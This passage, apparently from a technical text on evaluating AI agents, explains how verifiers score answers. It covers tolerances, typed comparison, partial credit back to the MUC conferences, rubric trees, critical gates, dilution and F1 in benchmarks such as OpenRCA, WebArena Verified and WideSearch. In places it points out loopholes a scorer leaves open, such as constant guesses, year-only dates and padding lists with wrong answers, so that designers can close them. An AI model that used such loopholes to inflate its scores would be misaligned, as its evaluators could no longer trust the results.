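In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later audited all 45 tasks at the hardest level and found grading errors in seven. They widened the interval by the default tolerance of NumPy, a numerical library, and accepted unrounded results where the reference was rounded. They also converted true-or-false values to text before comparing them, and accepted a journal's full name where the reference had its abbreviation. After these repairs, rounding and format accounted for only three of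 the 56 failures whose causes they traced. Most of the rest were real failures, such as computing the wrong quantity or running out of time.

One fix was to accept several answers to the same question. A task asked for a p-value, a measure of statistical significance, but its results contained three, so the verifier now accepts any of them. That is fair to agents that have already run, but a clearer question would be better for future agents.

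Rounding and computer arithmetic need separate tolerances. NumPy's default allows a relative difference of about one part in 100,000, or roughly 0.001 for a value near 96. That covers the small errors in how computers store decimals, but an answer of 96.12 would still fail against a reference of 96.124991 because they differ by about 0.005. A verifier can handle rounding by rounding the reference to as many decimals as the agent gave, but it must then require a minimum number of decimals, or it will accept 96.

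For measured quantities, the tolerance should reflect how precisely anyone could know the answer. OpenRCA, the benchmark of software failures that Gopal and Krishnan reanalyzed, accepts a failure's start time if it is within 60 seconds of the reference. Some tolerance is necessary because an agent could not have found the exact second from the monitoring data, which has one sample a minute. In one deployment, the true start times fell a median of 14 seconds from the nearest sample.

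Tolerance also gives credit to guesses. Gopal and Krishnan tried a predictor that ignores the data and always answers with the midpoint of the 30-minute window. It was within 60 seconds of the correct time in 8 of 70 cases in one deployment and 5 of 78 in another. A tolerance of five minutes either way would cover a third of the window. In the outage report, accepting 14:25 for 14:10 requires a fifteen-minute tolerance, which would let an agent match three of the four onsets by writing 14:20 for every finding. Scoring a constant guess is an easy check on any proposed tolerance.

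Numbers that serve as labels, such as error codes, years, port numbers and order numbers, need exact comparison rather than a tolerance. Error codes 502 and 504, for example, differ by less than half a percent but stand for different faults.

### Values at different levels of detail

Sometimes two values differ because one is more specific. A service such as the shop's checkout usually runs as several identical copies, which Kubernetes calls pods. If one pod fails, an agent might name the pod or the whole service. In OpenRCA's Market dataset, the permitted answers include 40 pods, 10 services and 6 machines, and the scorer requires an exact match.

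RCLAgent, an existing diagnostic system, often names a service where the reference names a pod. Gopal and Krishnan tested how much this mismatch affected its results. Under exact matching, RCLAgent named the right component in 8 of 70 cases. When they removed the pod numbers from both the predictions and the references, so that only the service had to match, the count rose to 14. The mismatch accounts for six of the 62 errors under exact matching.

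Gopal and Krishnan's own system did much better on components, with 33 of 70 correct when scored by a language model they used to diagnose its errors. On that count, granularity explains about a quarter of the 25-case gap between the systems, though this figure is rough because the two counts come from different scorers. The comparison was also uneven, because Gopal and Krishnan had told their system to name a single affected pod by its own name, and to name the service when at least three of its four pods were affected. RCLAgent had no such instruction, so it had to guess the naming convention as well as find the fault.

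RCLAgent's full score, the share of cases with every requested field right, stayed at zero out of 70 with the more forgiving comparator. Each OpenRCA case asks for some combination of component, reason and onset. RCLAgent predicts only components, and every case where it got the component right also asked for a reason, an onset or both.

Matching at the service level is useful for diagnosing a low score, but it is a poor permanent rule if the engineer has to restart one particular pod. Dates have the same problem. The *Ko-WideSearch* comparator uses the precision that both values share, so a bare year matches any full date in that year. Jeong needed this so that a term of office given as "1948-1960" would match one given with exact days. But an agent could then get credit for every date question by giving only the year. A safer rule is to compare at the precision the task asks for, accepting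 more precise answers but not less precise ones.

### Typed comparison in WebArena Verified

*WebArena* (2023) tests agents on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's scoring, defines three ways of checking a text answer. An exact match requires the whole output to equal the reference. A "must include" check looks for the reference anywhere in the output. A "fuzzy" match uses a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 WebArena tasks that used the "must include" check and only 45 that used an exact match, so an agent could often pass by giving the right answer along with wrong ones.

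The first repairs made the checks looser. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected 165 of the tasks, corrected 39 of them, and replaced exact matches with substring or fuzzy ones, since agents answer in ordinary sentences. *Surfer 2* replaced the string checks with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The judges tolerate harmless differences in wording and can reject a wrong answer that contains the right string. But five runs of the same model tend to repeat the same systematic errors, so voting mainly removes random variation. *Surfer 2* also corrected wrong labels on 71 tasks, which no comparator could have fixed.

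*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and replaced the substring checks and LLM judges with typed comparison. The verifier normalizes each value according to its type, such as date or number, and then requires an exact match. This requires the agent to return separate values. ServiceNow's notes on the benchmark's data format, *v1.0.0*, show the agent's answer changing from a plain string to a JSON record with an action, a status and a list of results.

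One task asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. An agent replied with a sentence containing the Buffalo airport's street, town, county, state, postcode and country. The new version asks for each airport's name, state and postcode in separate fields, and ServiceNow gives a sample answer with two airports. The old reply would now fail for a clear reason, because it leaves out an airport. Under the old wording, that omission was hard to separate from the question of what a full address contains.

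Checking the status field also catches an agent that runs out of steps while it happens to be on the right page. A check of the address alone would pass that agent.

*WebArena Verified* reduced false rejects by about 11% on the one baseline agent tested. This is weak evidence for typed comparison itself, because the same revision also repaired wrong references and clarified instructions. Part of the gain in reliability also comes from changing what the tasks ask. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes a task that used to ask for the main criticisms of a product and now asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check the new answer exactly, but the agent now filters a list instead of working out what customers disliked.

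Typed checks can also be brittle, because a verifier that no longer requires one expected wording may still require one expected route. For tasks that change a website, *WebArena Verified* checks the requests the browser sends. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent system that can create a forum post without sending the particular request the verifier checks for, so the verifier would reject the work even though the post exists. Baya's developers therefore kept the corrected task wording but went back to the older checks of the outcome. Anthropic advises against checking the route where possible, because agents regularly find valid approaches that designers did not foresee.

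### What the task has to specify

Strict matching is fair only if a competent agent can tell from the task which form of answer the verifier expects. Anthropic says more broadly that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Its guide mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked one particular location. It also describes tasks that told agents to reach a certain score when the grader required them to exceed it. Agents that followed the instructions lost credit, and some that ignored them did better.

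ServiceNow writes the format into the request. A task about monthly orders, for example, requires a list of objects with a "month" field and a "count" field. This defines the structure, but "May", "05" and "2022-05" would all be reasonable values for the month. Either the comparator has to accept all three, or the task has to specify one.

The outage task could prevent most of the mismatches in this section with a few sentences:

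- Return a JSON list with one finding for each component that failed.
- Name the service, not the pod, and use the names in the attached list.
- Give the onset in UTC, as hours and minutes, to the nearest minute.
- Give any error rate as a percentage with two decimal places.
- Describe the cause precisely enough for an engineer to know what to reverse or repair.

The list of names lets the verifier use exact matching without an alias table. It should cover every component in the shop, because a list of only the faulty ones would reveal the answer. A longer list also makes a random guess less likely to be right. OpenRCA supplies lists of both components and reasons, and Gopal and Krishnan calculate that picking one of each at random would be right about once in 840 tries on the Market dataset but once in 112 on the Bank dataset, whose lists are shorter.

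The cause is harder to specify. The designer could offer a list of causes, as OpenRCA does, and match the agent's choice exactly. But an agent that sees "feature flag disabled" among the options may pick it even if it couldn't have named the fault unaided. If the task is meant to test whether the agent can explain what went wrong, the cause has to remain free text, and a judge or a person has to compare it with the ground truth.

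## How much credit does a partly right answer earn?

Many verifiers give half a point to an answer that is partly right. The convention goes back at least to the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), a series of DARPA-funded competitions in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Programs read news reports and filled in templates, much as an agent fills in the fields of a finding. In the third conference, a template described a violent incident and had slots for details such as the date, location, perpetrators and targets. *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor, 1991) sorts each response into one of six categories by comparing it with an answer key.

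| Category | Answer key | Program's response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | filled | the same |
| Partial | filled | close to the key |
| Incorrect | filled | different |
| Missing | filled | blank |
| Spurious | blank | filled |
| Noncommittal | blank | blank |

"Spurious" here means only that the key was blank, so it covers every unlisted answer, true or false. A partial response counts as half a correct one:

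$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct} + 0.5 \times \text{partial}}{\text{possible}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct} + 0.5 \times \text{partial}}{\text{actual}}$$

"Possible" is the number of answers in the key, and "actual" is the number the program gave. Noncommittal slots count towards neither.

Chinchor's sample score report shows how much the half point for a partial answer can matter. The location slot had 118 possible answers, of which 88 were correct and 24 partial, so recall was (88 + 12)/118, or 0.85. It would have been 0.75 with no credit for partial answers and 0.95 with full credit. Over all slots, however, the half points added only about 0.02 to recall. Location accounted for 24 of the 61 partial answers in the report, probably because a program can easily name the right region but the wrong town.

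The scoring software awarded some of these half points automatically when the values belonged to a hierarchy. It showed many other mismatches to a person, who chose full, partial or no credit under written guidelines. Chinchor listed partial credit as one of the parts of the scheme that still needed closer study.

Two years later the organizers changed the main measure. Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* (1993), point out that recall and precision treat a wrong value as two mistakes, one missing answer and one spurious answer. They consider this a poor description of many errors, especially when the response is partly correct. Their new measure counts each error once and a partial answer as half an error:

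$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{incorrect} + 0.5 \times \text{partial} + \text{missing} + \text{spurious}}{\text{correct} + \text{partial} + \text{incorrect} + \text{missing} + \text{spurious}}$$

One comparison uses three imaginary programs, each with 10 correct and 10 partial answers. The first also has 25 incorrect answers and 10 spurious ones, which gives an error of 40/55, or 0.73. The other two have fewer incorrect answers but each leave 20 slots blank, and their error is also 0.73. The F1 scores of the three programs are 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. The programs therefore tie on error but not on F1, even though both formulas give partial answers half credit.

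By the seventh conference, the organizers had dropped partial credit. *MUC-7 Test Scores* (1998) still has a column for partial answers, but the formulas no longer use it. This removes an arbitrary number from the score, but it also means that a program that gets the region right and the town wrong scores no better than one that gets the continent wrong.

### Credit levels in current verifiers

Verifiers for AI agents again give partial credit, usually with a more specific definition of "partial". The judge in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* scores an agent's explanation of a fault as 1 if it means the same as the reference, 0.5 if it describes a similar resource or action but at least one key detail is missing or imprecise, and 0 if it is wrong or absent. For example, an agent gets 0.5 if it reports an updated configuration when the reference names the feature flag that somebody set. The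 search index entry in the outage report has the same weakness.

The judge scores an explanation only if the agent has named the right component. Otherwise an agent could earn credit by attaching a common cause, such as a full disk, to whatever component it picked. The judge then averages the explanation scores over the correctly named components, and an agent that names none correctly gets 0.

This average can mislead on its own. Suppose three components are at fault. An agent that finds one and explains it perfectly scores 1 for explanation. Another agent finds all three, explains two perfectly and gets half credit for a vague explanation of the third, so it scores 0.83. The first agent scores higher only because the average leaves out the two faults it missed, so the explanation score should be reported with recall.

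In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) give a partly right diagnosis an unusual share of full credit, 35%. They inject faults into a running Kubernetes system and score an agent's response out of 1, with 0.20 for detecting the fault, 0.30 for diagnosing it, 0.30 for fixing it and 0.20 for causing no new problems. To diagnose the fault, the agent picks a category from a list of about 24. The main category for that fault earns the full 0.30. A related category earns 0.105, which they call "near-miss credit".

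The rule gives partial credit because the diagnosis categories overlap. One category describes a processor that the system is slowing down, and another describes the badly set limit that causes the slowdown. An agent could explain the whole mechanism correctly in prose and then choose the category for the effect instead of the cause. Without partial credit, about 17% of the runs with correct reasoning scored zero for diagnosis.

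The rule makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them. An agent that explained the fault correctly still loses 65% of the diagnosis credit, while an agent that mistook the effect for the cause still gets 35%. A verifier that read the explanation could tell these two agents apart, and clearer categories would also help.

The overlap between categories doesn't justify choosing 0.35 over 0.5, and the choice can affect results. Raising the figure to 0.5 would add 0.045 to the score of every run with a related category. Odmark and colleagues used their scores to test whether agents do better when they can consult reports of past incidents, and found an average gain of 0.039, which was not statistically significant. If related categories were much more common in one group of runs than in the other, this choice could shift the comparison by an amount close to that gain.

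A verifier can report different kinds of success separately instead of setting how much credit a partly right answer earns. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that diagnoses faults in Meta's infrastructure. A judge checks whether each investigation identified the exact cause and whether it pointed engineers in a useful direction. It also scores how well the cited evidence supports the agent's claims. The system identified the exact cause in 45% of cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%, and its average evidence score was 80%.

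An agent gets no credit for an exact cause if it only restates the symptoms or names the affected component, and no credit for direction if it makes a broad guess. Under these rules, "configuration changed" would probably count as a useful direction for the search index fault but not as the exact cause.

Scoring useful directions and exact causes separately reveals differences that a blended score would hide. Diviner gave a useful direction in 65% of infrastructure and network faults and in 65% of traffic and scaling faults. It found the exact cause in 55% of the first group but only 42% of the second. Half-point scoring would rate it lower on traffic and scaling faults without showing that it gave a useful direction equally often in both groups.

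In a controlled comparison, Ghosh and colleagues tested the same model with and without the Diviner tools and procedures. With Diviner, the exact-cause score rose by 11 percentage points. The direction score rose by 5 points and the evidence score fell by 3, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The mean of the three scores would have risen by about 4 points without showing which ability had improved.

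Separate scores are better for understanding an agent but less convenient for leaderboards and reinforcement learning. Both need a single number, so someone has to decide how much credit a useful direction should earn.

### Credit for the outage report

Three levels of credit are enough for the outage report. A finding earns 1 if the component, cause and onset are all right. It earns 0.5 if the component is right and the only flaw is a wrong onset or a cause that is true but too vague. Anything else earns 0.

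| Submitted finding | Credit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| checkout service, memory limit too low, 14:05 | 1 | All three fields match the reference |
| payment gateway, expired certificate, 14:25 | 0.5 | The component and cause are right, but the onset is fifteen minutes late |
| search index, configuration changed, 14:30 | 0.5 | The component and onset are right, but the cause does not identify the feature flag |
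| checkout, too little memory allowed, 14:05 | 0 | It repeats the first finding, which has already earned the credit |
| mail queue, blocked, 14:40 | 0 | It matches no reference finding |

The two zeros do not mean that the agent was wrong, and whether either entry should also lower the score is a separate decision.

The half points in the table are less certain than they look. A verifier could instead calculate credit from the fields, and reasonable formulas give quite different results for the second and third entries.

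| Rule | Payment gateway | Search index |
|---|---|---|
| Every field must be right | 0 | 0 |
| Three levels, as above | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean of component, cause and onset | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Component must be right, then mean of cause and onset | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The same, with the cause counting twice as much as the onset | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last three rules give the vague cause half credit. Two of them weight the fields equally and score the search index entry above the payment gateway entry. That order is wrong for an engineer, who can act on the certificate but not on an unidentified change. Doubling the weight of the cause makes the two scores equal, so the payment gateway entry scores higher only if the cause counts more than twice as much as the onset.

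The three-level rule also gives the two entries equal credit. It is coarse, but a person can apply it by hand and see immediately why a finding got the credit it did.

### Weighted means and rubric trees

A long task can involve thousands of small checks, which are hard to weight sensibly in a flat list. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) arranges them in a tree. Agents in this benchmark try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, each graded with its own rubric. The top of the tree stands for the whole replication. Below it are the paper's main contributions, then the parts of each contribution, and so on down to the leaves, which are requirements narrow enough for a judge to mark 0 or 1. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total.

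The score of each node above the leaves is the weighted average of its children's scores. *ClawForge* uses the same formula but applies it only once, to a flat list of checks.

A leaf's share of the final score is the product of the weight shares at each level down to that leaf. If a contribution has half of the total weight, an experiment has a quarter of that contribution's weight, and a leaf has a fifth of that experiment's weight, the leaf is worth 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 2.5%, of the final score.

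In a tree, a topic's weight need not depend on how many checks it has. Suppose the designer of the outage task wrote six checks about the search index and two about the backup job. In a flat list with equal weights, the search index would count three times as much as the backup job. In a tree, the designer can give the two faults equal weight and divide each share among its own checks. *PaperBench* has rubrics that range from 94 to 2,551 nodes, but each paper gets one score and counts equally in the average.

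Repeated checks can distort the weights in the same way. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the data company Scale AI, describes a task in which an agent had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. The verifier scored the same figures in all three files, so the agent earned credit several times for one right answer and would presumably have lost it several times for one wrong answer. Scale's team merged the repeated criteria.

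Starace and colleagues also use the tree to reward progress. Some leaves cover whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether it produced the paper's result. The result leaves would be enough to define a successful replication, but if they were the only leaves, an agent that wrote good code and failed at the last step would get no credit.

Credit for progress is useful only if that progress tends to lead to a correct final result. *PaperBench* has a cheaper version that grades only the code and never runs it. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on this version correlated at 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark, which Starace and colleagues call weak. So an agent's code score is at best a rough guide to whether its replication will work.

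### Critical nodes and dependent fields

A weighted average lets success on one requirement make up for failure on another. Sometimes that makes no sense. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-research tasks, deals with this by marking some nodes in its rubric trees as critical. If a critical node fails, its parent gets zero. If all the critical nodes pass, the parent gets the average of the others. The score *s* of a parent node *v* is therefore:

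$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1} \\ \text{mean of the non-critical children} & \text{if every critical child scores 1} \\ 1 & \text{if every child is critical and scores 1} \end{cases}$$

One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. Each piece is a non-critical node, and the budget is critical. An agent that finds four suitable pieces gets 0.8 if it stays within the budget and 0 if it exceeds it. Within each piece, all the requirements are critical, so a wardrobe of the right color but the wrong size earns no credit.

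*CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, uses the same formula. Passing a critical node adds nothing to the average and only allows the other nodes to count. A critical node must also score exactly 1 or its parent gets zero, so marking a large branch as critical loses all the partial credit inside it. For example, if a critical branch earns 0.95 from its sub-branches, the parent still gets zero.

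*Mind2Web 2* also lets the designer put two nodes in sequence when one field depends on another, so that the verifier skips the second if the first fails. For example, if a task asks for a particular paper and its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper cannot give a meaningful address.

Sequences and critical nodes both prevent an agent from earning credit for an irrelevant address, but they score a partly right answer differently. If the agent finds the right paper but gives the wrong address, it gets 0.5 when the two are ordinary nodes in sequence. It gets 0 when the paper is a critical node and the address is the only other node, because the average then covers only the address.

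The designer of the outage task faces the same choice about the component. The verifier should ignore the cause and onset if the component is wrong, since "expired certificate" deserves no credit when it describes the wrong service. But an agent might correctly name the payment gateway and get the cause and onset wrong. This finding earns 0 if the component is a critical node, and a third if the three fields are in sequence with equal weights. The three-level rule also gives it 0, which is harsh if the engineers didn't know the gateway was involved, but fair if they already knew from an alarm.

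### How an average hides a fatal error

Suppose a verifier checks twenty equally weighted items in a financial memo, and the agent gets everything right except the company's net profit. The memo scores 19/20, or 0.95. Evaluators use the term "dilution" when a serious error barely lowers the score like this. Here the score drops by only 5%, even though a reader who relied on the memo could make a disastrous decision.

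Giving the important item a larger weight helps less than one might expect. If the other nineteen items each have a weight of 1, an item with weight *w* accounts for *w*/(*w* + 19) of the score. A wrong net profit would need a weight of 19 to remove half the score and 171 to remove 90%. No finite weight reduces the score to zero, so a designer who wants the memo to fail because of this error has to use a gate.

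Ordinary weighting schemes are much weaker than that. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, describes the weights in ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with 931 criteria. AI researchers gave core findings a weight of 3, supporting points a weight of 2 and nice-to-have details a weight of 1. Core findings make up 14% of the criteria, so even with triple weight they account for only about 23% of the total weight. An agent that missed every core finding but met all the other criteria would still score about 0.77.

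The Kubernetes scoring has the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that detects, diagnoses and fixes the fault but breaks something else in the process loses only the 0.20 for avoiding new problems, and scores 0.80. Such an agent gets less than full credit, as Odmark and colleagues want, but whether 0.80 is low enough depends on what it broke.

Shi and colleagues at Scale AI measured dilution directly. They used coding models to generate 603 verifiers, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. They then falsified the most important number in each deliverable from 38 professional office tasks, an error that would make the document unusable in practice.

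None of the 38 verifiers failed the falsified document. Twenty-five gave it full credit, and the other thirteen detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%. If those thirteen removed all the credit for the falsified item, then the most important number in the document carried only about 1/250 to a ninth of the total weight in those verifiers.

The thirteen verifiers had a weighting problem, which a gate could fix. In the other twenty-five, no check responded to the falsified number, so a gate would not have helped until someone wrote a check that did. About two thirds of the failures therefore came from missing or ineffective checks and one third from dilution.

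The test covers only 38 tasks and one kind of error, and Scale chose both. It is still good evidence that knowing a verifier gives the reference answer full marks doesn't help much in predicting how it will score a wrong one.

### When a gate rejects good work

Shi and colleagues recommend combining gates with graded credit. A few strict checks cover the core facts, so a wrong headline number fails the whole deliverable. The verifier gives credit for everything else item by item, so that an agent in training can learn from gradual improvements. They do not report what happened to the 38 falsified documents after they added gates, so the argument for this design rests on the arithmetic of dilution.

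The main risk is that the check behind the gate is wrong. The same analysis gives an example from OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of long office tasks, in which an agent must arrange a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that schedules the meeting by a slightly different route, or with a small difference in format or timing, can get zero, the same score as an agent that never tried.

All-or-nothing grading can also rank weaker agents above stronger ones. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist from ten files. The verifier compares the output with a reference file in a single check and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, one of the strongest models scored 0 on this task and two weaker models scored 1.

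Shi and colleagues treat this as a grading failure, but one task is not enough to establish that, because strong models do sometimes make serious mistakes that weaker ones avoid. A score of 0 alone does not show whether the strong model missed the letter or put one entry in the wrong format.

Like all-or-nothing scoring, a gate magnifies the verifier's own mistakes. If a faulty check wrongly fails a sound report, the report loses 0.05 when the check is one of twenty equal items, but loses its whole score when the check is a gate.

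The balance also changes as agents improve. Suppose the gate catches every fatal error and wrongly fails 5% of the sound reports. If 20 of 100 reports contain a fatal error, the gate rejects those 20 and about 4 of the 80 sound ones, so one rejection in six is a mistake. If only one of the 100 contains a fatal error, the gate rejects that one and about 5 of the 99 sound ones, so five rejections in six are mistakes. The same gate that worked well when agents often made fatal errors can become the main source of error in a benchmark of strong agents.

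Designers can reduce this risk by reserving gates for facts that a program can compare reliably, such as a total in a named spreadsheet cell, and not using them for wording or layout. They can also cap the score instead of setting it to zero. With a cap of 0.5, a report with a fatal error still can't score high, but a sound report that fails a gate by mistake keeps half its credit.

A gate can also sit lower in the tree. In the outage report, the component gates only one finding. If the verifier fails to match the alias "payments" to the payment gateway, the agent loses credit for that finding but keeps its credit for the others. A gate on the whole report suits only an error that makes the rest useless or dangerous, such as a recommendation to delete the shop's customer database.

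### What half a point means and who decides

Partial credit means different things in these schemes. In *PaperBench*, it measures progress towards a result. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, it goes to an explanation that leaves out a detail. The 0.35 in the Kubernetes scoring partly makes up for overlapping categories, so it reflects a flaw in the answer list as much as a flaw in the agent's answer. Two agents with the same total may therefore have earned it for different reasons.

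Adding up half points also assumes that two partly right findings are worth as much as one fully right finding. They may be worth more or less than that to the shop's engineers, who could act on two findings with late onsets almost as well as on two perfect ones, but might not be able to repair anything based on two findings with vague causes.

The size of the partial credit can decide which agent wins. Suppose one agent gets 6 of 10 findings fully right and misses the other 4, while a second gets 3 fully right and 7 partly right. With half credit, the second agent leads by 6.5 to 6. With 0.35, the figure in the Kubernetes scoring, the first leads by 6 to 5.45. The order changes at 3/7 (about 0.43). An evaluator can easily repeat the calculation with several values, and should publish any change in the ranking along with the result.

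The credit for a partly right answer also depends on how the rubric weights each requirement, and designers set these weights in different ways. For each paper that agents had to reproduce, Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric with one of its original authors, which took several weeks, and set the weights by hand. They weighted requirements by importance rather than difficulty, so an agent gains more from reproducing a central result than from completing a hard but minor step. *PentestJudge* (2025), which grades how agents carry out authorized attacks on computer systems, leaves the weights to whoever designs the rubric. These weights affect an agent's combined score but not the paper's measures of the judge's accuracy.

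Other developers choose weights by experiment. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *F2DR*, score AI search systems on the information they retrieve, how they plan their searches and their final answers. They use weights of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 because this combination performed best in their tests. Weights chosen this way depend on what the tests rewarded, so an experiment on search questions can't show how much credit an outage report should lose for a wrong onset.

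Experts are probably the best source of weights when the score should reflect usefulness, provided they judge whole submissions as well as individual criteria. The designer of the outage task could show engineers pairs of reports, for example one that puts the onset too late and one that gives a vague cause, and ask which they would rather receive. If their choices regularly contradict the scores, the weights need to change.

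The verifier should keep each finding's label as well as its credit. The MUC score reports printed the number of correct, partial, incorrect, missing and spurious answers beside the final percentages, so readers can still work out, more than thirty years later, what the location score would have been without the half points.

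## How do missing findings lower the score?

The agent's outage report omits the backup job, which is one of the reference findings. The verifier has no submitted finding to pair with it, so it gives no credit, which lowers recall and therefore F1.

Suppose a submission earns a total credit of *c*, with *s* submitted findings and *r* reference findings. Precision is *c*/*s*, recall is *c*/*r*, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

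$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{s + r}$$

Omissions lower F1 less than they lower recall. An agent that correctly submits five of ten reference findings and nothing else has a recall of 0.50 but an F1 of 10/15, or 0.67. Recall is therefore worth checking alongside F1 when the list needs to be complete.

### The outage report under different rules

The denominator of F1 is 9, the sum of five submitted findings and four reference findings. One submitted finding is fully correct, two are partly correct, and the repeated finding and the one about the mail queue get no credit.

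| What earns credit | Credit | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a report with every finding right and nothing extra | none | not used | 0 |
| Fully right findings | 1 | 1/4 | 2/9, or 0.22 |
| Fully right findings, with half credit for partly right ones | 2 | 2/4 | 4/9, or 0.44 |
| Any finding paired with a reference finding | 3 | 3/4 | 6/9, or 0.67 |
| Any paired finding, after removing the repeat | 3 | 3/4 | 6/8, or 0.75 |

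The same report scores anywhere from 0 to 0.75.

A verifier can also count individual fields. The ground truth has 12 fields and the submission has 15. The agent gets three fields right for the checkout service and two each for the payment gateway and the search index, seven in total, so F1 is 14/27, or 0.52. Under this rule, the agent loses three fields for missing the backup job and only one for the late onset.

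When only fully correct findings count, a flawed finding lowers the score more than a missing one. If the agent deleted its payment gateway entry, its F1 would rise from 2/9 to 2/8, even though the engineer would no longer learn about the expired certificate. With half credit, the same deletion lowers F1 from 4/9 to 3/8. This is a good reason to give partial credit when incomplete findings are still useful.

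### WideSearch: tables, rows and cells

In the 200 web-research tasks of *WideSearch*, how capable agents appear depends heavily on the unit being scored. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with its date, name, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. The verifier pairs rows by date, compares the concert name and country exactly, and uses a judge for the city and venue. In a study of 100 of the tasks, people took 2.3 hours and consulted 44 web pages on average.

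Wong and colleagues report three measures. The success rate is the share of tables that match the reference, with no missing, wrong or extra data. Row-level F1 counts a row as correct only if all its cells are right. Cell-level F1, which they call item-level, counts each cell separately.

OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, included a small example in its *WideSearch* tests (2026). The task was to list clinics near Fresno, California, in five columns. The reference had six clinics. The agent found three and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one of them.

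| Unit | Right | Submitted | In the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4/9, or 44.4% |
| Cell | 14 | 15 | 30 | 28/45, or 62.2% |

The agent missed half of the clinics but still got a cell-level score above 60%, because almost everything it did submit was right.

When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best system, which used several copies of OpenAI's o3 model, completed 5.1% of the tables and had a cell-level F1 of 57.3. Wong and colleagues also gave another model, Kimi K2, up to 128 attempts at each task and kept the best score. Its cell-level F1 approached 80, but it produced a complete table for fewer than 20% of the tasks. Even these figures overstate the model's performance, because picking the best attempt requires the ground truth.

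People also struggled to complete the tables. Ten people each worked alone on two tasks, using any tools they liked. They completed 20% of the tables, and their cell-level F1 was 82.4.

The size of the tables explains much of the low success rate. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of getting each cell right, independently of the others, it would get the entire concert table right only about 7% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when an agent misses a whole tour, so the actual chance could be higher. Still, a very accurate agent can have a low success rate on tables this large.

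Those results are now out of date. *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits each table among several agents and lets them see one another's partial results. In August 2026, OpenRouter tested single models with a search tool that returned only excerpts from web pages.

| System | Complete tables | Cell-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, several agents (2025) | 5.1% | 57.3 |
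| *Web2BigTable* (April 2026) | 38.5% | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search (August 2026) | 21.0% | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 with search (August 2026) | 20.2% | 68.2 |

Claude Opus 5 completed almost as many tables as GPT-5.6 Sol, although its cell-level F1 was nearly 16 points lower. This could happen if Claude did very well on some tables and returned little or nothing usable for others. *Web2BigTable* completed far more tables than GPT-5.6 Sol with a slightly lower cell-level F1. Cell-level F1 is therefore a poor guide to the number of complete tables. These results don't show which system is better, because the test conditions differed.

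The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares six models and gives the highest recent score, 86.3, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. This is presumably cell-level F1, since even the best models complete far fewer than 86% of tables.

Missing data still lowers agents' scores more than wrong data does. Wong and colleagues found recall well below precision throughout their tests. In *SearchOS-V1*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same with ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, which had a cell-level precision of 82.9 and a recall of 70.2. Their own system keeps a map of the cells still empty and sends agents to fill them. It reached a precision of 83.9 and a recall of 79.7, so nearly all of its advantage over ReAct came from finding more of the data.

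Zhang and colleagues also tested *Web2BigTable*. Its best cell-level F1 in three runs was 73.8, lower than the average of 80.1 that Huang and colleagues had reported over four runs. A score for an agent system is hard to interpret without details of the model and the test.

### DeepSearchQA: stopping too early and hedging

Many list questions don't need a table. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions, most of which ask for every item that meets some conditions. One asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. No single source has the whole answer, so an agent has to work out when its list is complete.

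The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the question, the reference and the agent's response. It marks each reference item as found or not found, then lists any answers in the response that are not in the reference. These two results are enough to calculate precision, recall and F1, and to put the response in one of four classes.

| Class | Example response | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
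| Fully correct | Belgium, France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct with extraneous answers | Belgium, France, Italy | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Partially correct | Belgium | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Fully incorrect | Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Belgium, Italy" would also be partially correct, so this class includes responses with wrong additions as well as omissions. Single-answer questions have a stricter rule. An agent that answers "Canberra or Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia fails, although the F1 formula would give it 0.67.

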